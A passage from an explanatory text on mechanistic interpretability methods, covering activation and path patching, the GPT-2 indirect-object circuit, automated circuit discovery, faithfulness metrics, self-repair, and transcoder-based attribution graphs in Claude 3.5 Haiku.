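An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the three runs give these scores:

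| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Patched | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The effect is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75, so this one activation restores three quarters of the difference.

The pair of prompts determines which parts the experiment can find. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a part that represents only the language or the type of question has the same activation in both runs, and patching it has no effect. To find the parts that represent the language, a researcher could patch from an Italian version of the prompt.

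A logit difference can also mislead. If a patch lowered the logit for "Rome" to 10 and left "Paris" at 10, the effect would be 0.5 even though the patch had not raised the logit for the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, still trust this measure most, partly because each part of a transformer adds to the logits. The effect on probability is less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

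The direction of the patch also affects which parts it finds. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary. Suppose the behaviour requires both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone does nothing, because B is still intact. A researcher who patches in only one direction could miss both parts.

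### Path patching

Patching a part changes the input to everything after it. If part A raises the logit difference by 1 directly and by another 2 through part B, patching A shows only the total of 3. Path patching separates the two routes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a version for attention heads:

1. Run the model on the original input and on a replacement input, and store all the activations.
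2. Run it on the original input again. Give head A its activation from the replacement input, hold every other head at its original activation, and record what now reaches the chosen receiver, such as head B or the final output.
3. Run the model on the original input once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it respond normally.

The change in logit difference measures the effect of the route from A to the receiver. The model recomputes its MLPs in the second step, so this "direct" route can pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

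### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. On more than 100,000 such sentences, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

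A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Working backwards from the output, the researchers found 26 heads in seven classes that appear to carry out this procedure.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
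| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, which also signals the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring this signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute to the answer when the name movers are missing |

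(The "S" stands for the subject of the sentence, "John".)

The researchers also tested what the name mover heads do by passing each name directly through a head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended only to that name. The name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to carry two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in activations with the position signal reversed, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing both signals gave −3.16. The results roughly fit

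LD ≈ 2.31·position + 0.99·name

where each signal is 1 in its original form and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it comes from an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than the name.

The circuit also suggested a way to make the model give wrong answers. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding one raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. An extra sentence about "John" had no such effect (0.4%), so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

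### Three scores for a circuit

To test how well the 26 heads explain the behaviour, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit. They computed the averages from sentences with three unrelated names. In the original sentences, one name always appears twice, so averaging over them would have preserved the information they wanted to remove.

Writing F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for a set of heads, their three criteria are:

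- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.
- Completeness requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, losing the same heads should affect both equally. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a targeted search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09.
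- Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter, at least once some set of other heads is gone. Every head passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A gap of 3.09 is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest completeness test. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, a better faithfulness score than the full circuit's. Leaving out heads that oppose the right answer can offset the effect of leaving out heads that support it, so the score may not show that either is missing. The study also left the MLPs in place without explaining them, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

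### Pruning edge by edge

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats heads and MLPs as nodes, and the routes between them through the residual stream as edges. Starting at the output and working backwards, it repeats the same test:

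1. Temporarily replace the activation that travels along one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's output.
3. Remove the edge permanently if the increase is below a threshold, τ, and otherwise keep it.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

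Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. These covered all five types of component in the known circuit, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But ACDC's results were sensitive to the threshold, the metric and the corrupted prompts, and it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small.

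ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge, which is expensive even in a small model. Edge attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect of every edge from slopes. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used the estimate

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation along an edge, L is a measure such as the logit difference, and the slope comes from the clean run. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates all the slopes together. KL divergence doesn't work as L because it is at its minimum in the clean run, where all its slopes are zero.

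The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose L = ReLU(e − 1), and e falls from 2 to 0. L falls from 1 to 0, but the slope at e = 2 is 1, so the estimated fall is 2. If e instead rises from 0 to 2, the slope at the start is 0, so the estimated change is 0, although L rises by 1. A variant called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the slope at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. Here the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimated change is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct.

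Syed and colleagues found that edge attribution patching recovered known circuits better than ACDC overall. But on a task where a small model completes Python documentation, the method's scores were only weakly related to the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27). Evidently, a method can rank edges well enough to choose a circuit without accurately estimating each edge's effect. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept gave better results than attribution patching alone.

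### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared these methods on several models and tasks. Their measure of faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every part has its corrupted activation. They built circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measured the area between the resulting curve and a constant value of 1. A score of 0 is best.

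| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |

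(A dash means that the method was too expensive to run.)

EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching, which the other methods try to approximate, did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing thousands. A learned mask considers many edges together, but it also did worse than EAP-IG on average.

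*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that, in a competition based on this benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied EAP-IG, an automated method, to somewhat larger models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and kept the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. *MechRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single pruning policy on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small, and the policy also found a faithful circuit for a behaviour it was not trained on.

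Most of these methods still need matched pairs of prompts. These are easy to write from templates, but much harder to write for ordinary text or multi-step behaviour (*Beyond Patching*, 2026).

A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits containing 5% of a model's edges, using prompts from one task or an even mixture of two. In one model, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic but 0.04 on indirect objects. The indirect-object circuit scored 1.06 on its own task but 0.15 on arithmetic. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on indirect objects. Someone who didn't know the prompts combined two tasks could easily have taken it for one mechanism that handles both.

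### When other heads make up the loss

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads contributed much more to the right answer and the negative name movers counteracted it less. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make an important part look almost irrelevant when it is ablated.

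*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to show that an output can stay unchanged after an ablation for two reasons. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is the contribution of a later part. If f is always −x, the later part cancels x, so y is 0 whether or not x is ablated. If f is normally 0 but becomes u when x is ablated, the later part replaces the missing x, so y is always u. Ablating x doesn't change y in either case, but x contributes to the normal output only in the second.

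The problem is less severe if compensation is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that compensation made up about 70% of a lost effect, which leaves 30% detectable by ablation. In the indirect-object circuit, however, only 5% remained, which could easily have escaped notice.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backups by removing the main heads, then measuring how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining head. Ordinary ablation scores barely separated the eight known backups from other heads (0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the new scores reached 0.94. The method needs a set of main heads to remove, so it extends a circuit that researchers have already partly found.

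The term "repair" may also be misleading. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the compensation in this circuit comes from heads that already oppose the name movers in the intact model. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and other heads always subtract half of whatever the name movers add. Removing the name movers then lowers the logit difference by only 1.5, because the other heads no longer have anything to oppose. This happens without any head switching on to replace the name movers. Opposition can't account for every case, though. The same paper cites earlier work by Rushing and Nanda that attributed self-repair partly to the model's rescaling step and partly to a small number of neurons.

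### Scores that change with the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, which replacement value to use, which token positions to change, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Small changes in these choices often led to very different faithfulness scores.

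The choices also affect which parts a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda searched for the indirect-object heads by swapping the second "John" for "Mary" and, separately, by adding random noise to its token vector. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, the swap detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but neither of the two main duplicate token heads, while noise detected two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate token head. Neither method found more than one of the three name movers. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because noise can push activations outside their normal range, where heads may behave differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation may also change the circuit that an automated search recovers.

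Different ablations test different tasks. If the corrupted prompt replaces "Mary" with an unrelated name, the circuit only has to find information that distinguishes the two names. Ablating everything with zeros would also require it to process English grammar. Miller and colleagues don't conclude that faithfulness scores are useless. A score can support a precise claim, such as "these heads are enough to choose between the two names, given everything the prompts have in common", but not the general claim that the model uses only these heads.

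### Waking a dormant pathway

Researchers can also patch a single direction within an activation, which seems to offer a way to find the exact feature a part uses. For activations a and b from two prompts and a direction v of length 1, patching from a into b gives

b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)·v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can succeed even though the model never uses the direction in that way. Suppose an activation has two numbers and only the second affects the output. One prompt produces a = (1, 0) and another produces b = (−1, 0), so the prompts differ only in the number that has no effect. Patching along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) replaces b's component along v with a's, which turns b into (0, 1). The output changes because the second number, which is 0 on both prompts, is now 1. Replacing all of b with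 a gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

A typical MLP layer has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on its output. Training a direction until patching it changes the answer can combine one of these dimensions with a dormant direction that does affect the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching a direction Makelov and colleagues found in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers reduced the logit difference on the indirect-object task by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer changed it by only 8%.

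Such results can also be read another way. The model may really represent the feature along two directions whose effects on the output cancel, so that the patch merely disturbs the balance. In the two-number example, these would be (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), since the values along both differ between the prompts. Makelov and colleagues considered this unlikely to be the general explanation, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would then have to contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues replied that these interventions can still be meaningful. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes their defence as the practical one that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and control the output. This is a good reason to steer a model with such a direction, but only weak evidence that the model itself uses the direction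 for the feature.

Patching the whole activation for comparison is a useful but inconclusive check. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that they could confirm by other experiments on the same task, yet *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that its effect was also larger than that of patching the whole activation. Makelov's team had support for this direction because they knew from the circuit where the position signal should be and which heads should respond to it. They also consider the residual stream a safer place to look for directions than the inside of an MLP.

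### Several circuits, one behaviour

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, and tested every possible circuit by running it without the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

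As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

Some of this variety arises because the test is lenient. If either of two pathways is enough to produce the answer, each passes as a perfect circuit even though the network uses both. Each would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, because removing that pathway would disable the circuit but not the network. The criterion would help less in determining what the neurons mean, since different sets of labels can fit the same activations. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account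 for all the network's states. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks.

Evidence from real language models is more mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons that seemed to produce the answers to ordinary questions, using models from three families. Alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. A circuit for a high-confidence answer may therefore be easier to identify, though the tests covered only neurons within each chosen group.

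Two circuits with different parts might still perform the same computation, which would make the choice between them matter less. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study that found this when researchers varied the inputs but kept the task the same. The paper's own experiments varied seven reasonable choices of method and produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Anyone who reports a circuit should therefore check whether other reasonable choices produce the same circuit and, if they don't, whether the alternatives behave the same way under further interventions.

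## Tracing interactions between features on one input

An attention head or a whole MLP layer does many unrelated things across different texts, so a circuit made of such parts shows only roughly what information passes between them. Features from sparse autoencoders would be more informative nodes. But features in one layer affect those in the next through an MLP, whose nonlinearity makes each connection depend on what else is active. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Raising x1 from 0 to 1 then raises the output by 1 when x2 is 1 but has no effect when x2 is 0, so no single number describes the connection from x1 to the output.

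### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the layer's output y from its input x:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec·z + b_dec

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ·Σ|z_i|

Each entry of z is a feature. Its encoder vector e determines what activates it, and it adds its decoder vector d, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A feature s in one layer therefore contributes z_s·(d_s·e_t) to the input of a feature t in a later layer. The virtual weight d_s·e_t is the same for every text, so this contribution varies only with the activation z_s. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this way of tracing circuits through MLPs. In language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, its transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

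Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads from one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ·Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c·‖d_ℓ,i‖·a_ℓ,i)

Here d_ℓ,i is all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features, as it does in JumpReLU autoencoders.

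Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, which makes graphs long and repetitive. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these features into features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

### The replacement model

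A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues built one for an 18-layer research model, using 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

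A replacement that is wrong half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two changes:

- They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation.
- They freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation (the model's rescaling step) at their values from the original run.

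The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

Freezing the attention proportions and the normalisation divisor makes the contributions between features linear. Doubling a feature's activation would normally change both the information an attention head moves and the proportions in which it mixes information from different positions. If the proportion for one position is fixed at 0.8, doubling the feature doubles its contribution. Normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole residual stream, and freezing makes that number constant. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation threshold.

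### Edges and pruning

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the virtual weight on this prompt. The virtual weight adds up every linear route from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold.

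Suppose a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 1. A "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "state" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.25 contributes 0.5, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total input is 2.8, which is above the threshold, so the "Texas" feature has an activation of 2.8. Removing "Dallas" leaves an input of 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 2.8 to 0, even though the edge from "Dallas" was only 2. An edge is an exact share of a feature's input, but it doesn't always predict the effect of ablating the feature it comes from.

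Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix N.
2. Add up the routes of every length: B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I.
3. Score each node by its total influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and keep the highest-scoring nodes until they account for 80% of the total.
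4. Score the remaining edges in a similar way and keep those that account for 98%.

If "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin" and "Dallas" supplies 70% of the input to "Texas", then "Dallas" has an influence of 35% on "say Austin" through this route. Pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Because the first step discards the signs of the inputs, two strong inputs that cancel each other out both count as important.

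### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which it gave a probability of 98%. It could have worked out that the state was Texas or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers sorted the features in the graph into groups by hand. Their "Texas" group contained features for various Texan subjects, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. One feature in the "say Austin" group activated on landmarks in central Texas, but they classified it by the word it promoted. The graph had these main routes:

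- "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features.
- "Dallas" features also activate "say Austin" features directly.

So the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut. To test the graph, the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features in the original model. This reduced the activation of the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%).

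They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the corresponding "California" features. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California", and the model output "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the same experiment with four other places.

| Features that replaced "Texas" | Strength of the new features | Most likely answer |
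|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

These swaps are strong evidence that the model can use an intermediate representation of a place to choose the capital. They don't show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. The researchers also intervened forcefully, setting the inhibited features to −2 times their normal activation, because setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

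The interventions hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects of one feature on another within that range have to match the graph. Only the effects in later layers, and especially those on the model's answer, test whether the graph is accurate.

### Sums and rhymes

In the graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while parallel paths estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph predicted which path each inhibition would disrupt, but not always the resulting number.

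This graph also has a layer of "lookup" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The argument that rules out exclusive-or for a weighted sum also shows why the model needs an intermediate step. A feature that reads the two numbers directly has an input of the form f(first) + g(second). If it detected "the sum is 5", it would be active for 1+4 and 2+3 but not for 1+3 or 2+4. However,

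[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

so if both inputs on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too.

The researchers at first mislabelled a "6 plus 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5", because their examples of ordinary text showed what came next. They avoided such errors by checking features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Such an exhaustive check is impossible for a feature about refusing requests, for example.

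Some graphs have contradicted the researchers' expectations. In a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had assumed that Haiku chose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. Changing the "rabbit" features altered the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

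### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence calculated from the graph. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

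Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, hosts an overview of this research that argues that existing tools, though imperfect, can already answer many important questions. This is a reasonable conclusion from the successful cases, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to understand one particular output, because the chance of getting a satisfying graph is about one in four.

### Tracing a known mechanism

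A stricter test is to trace a behaviour that researchers have already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traced how GPT-2 small completes the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC on this task, and Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found individual MLP neurons that promote years after the given one and suppress years before it.

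Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder had 589,824 features, with 79 active per token, and the replacement model achieved a token accuracy of 59%. Many of the most influential features did concern larger numbers, and the method found them without the custom experiments of the original study. But the mechanism looked messier:

- The feature with the strongest effect on "18" promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90.
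- Another feature affected the output only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison.
- One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.
- One promoted even years after odd ones, and in ordinary text it activated before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many, so using more prompts might have filtered out some of these oddities. The analysis also considered each feature's direct effect separately, although the features act together. Still, the result suggests that a transcoder's features can capture the right subject matter but divide up the computation differently from the network's own neurons.

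### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing attention patterns leaves a large gap in the explanation. When Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the original kind of graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

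score(t, s) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i·a_j·(d_iᵀ·W_QK·d_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here i indexes the features at the query position t, j indexes those at the key position s, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so they used sparse autoencoders at every layer and considered only edges between neighbouring layers. Using sparse autoencoders meant losing the linear contributions through MLPs that transcoders provide.

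In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model predicted common aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough.

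In another example, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18+5=23. The researchers had initially hypothesised that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

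The method explains attention scores better than it explains attention patterns, because how much attention a position receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. A head may attend to one position mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

### What a graph leaves out

Error nodes can hide the most important part of a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A transcoder is likely to predict worst on unusual inputs like this one, which may also be the inputs a safety researcher most wants to understand.

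Graphs also show only active features, although a feature's absence can matter. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the "can't answer" features were suppressed, but they don't appear in the graph. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

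A graph also holds for only one prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, even though many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". Grouping similar features by hand makes a graph easier to read, but the groups may not apply to other prompts. The virtual weights that don't pass through attention are the same for every prompt, but they include many large interference weights between features that never activate together.

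### The right output by a different mechanism

A sparse autoencoder only describes what is in a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder also makes a claim about how the layer computes its output. That claim can be false even if every prediction is accurate. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

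y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Trained on random inputs, a transcoder recovered almost exactly these features. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognised this point and produced the whole answer at once:

contribution to y = p·ReLU(λ·(p·x) − b)

The original network has no such feature. The sparsity penalty favours it because one active feature does the work of three.

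With λ = 1 and b = 2, the extra feature alone gives the right answer at p, since 3 − 2 = 1. If the first input falls to 0.5, the ReLU gives 0.5 and the first three outputs become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the real network gives (0.5, 1, 1). A graph for p would show each of these outputs depending on all three inputs, but in the real network each depends on only one.

Olah notes that a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the model when it has to match it after every layer. A cross-layer transcoder has more room because its features can write directly to later layers, which the loss encourages. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √2, and tanh levels off, so letting an active feature write to another layer adds less to the loss than activating a second feature there. The Copenhagen example may be a case of this. The per-layer graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features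 reinforcing each other over several layers, and the shorter cross-layer graph did not show this.

One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the layer's slopes as well as its outputs, by adding a penalty on ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖², where each J is a Jacobian. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, but some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presented the work as very preliminary and doubted that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where some of the slopes may be by-products of superposition.

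### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids an unfaithful replacement for the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues had tried this and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on all their measures. But they selected neurons by activation strength, and a strongly active neuron may have little effect on the output.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced circuits over MLP neurons that performed as well as equally sparse circuits over sparse-autoencoder features. It also reproduced earlier findings from cross-layer transcoders. These results weaken the case for training a dictionary before tracing a circuit, since the training takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. But using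 neurons brings back the original difficulty with nonlinearities, so researchers have to estimate their effects from slopes.

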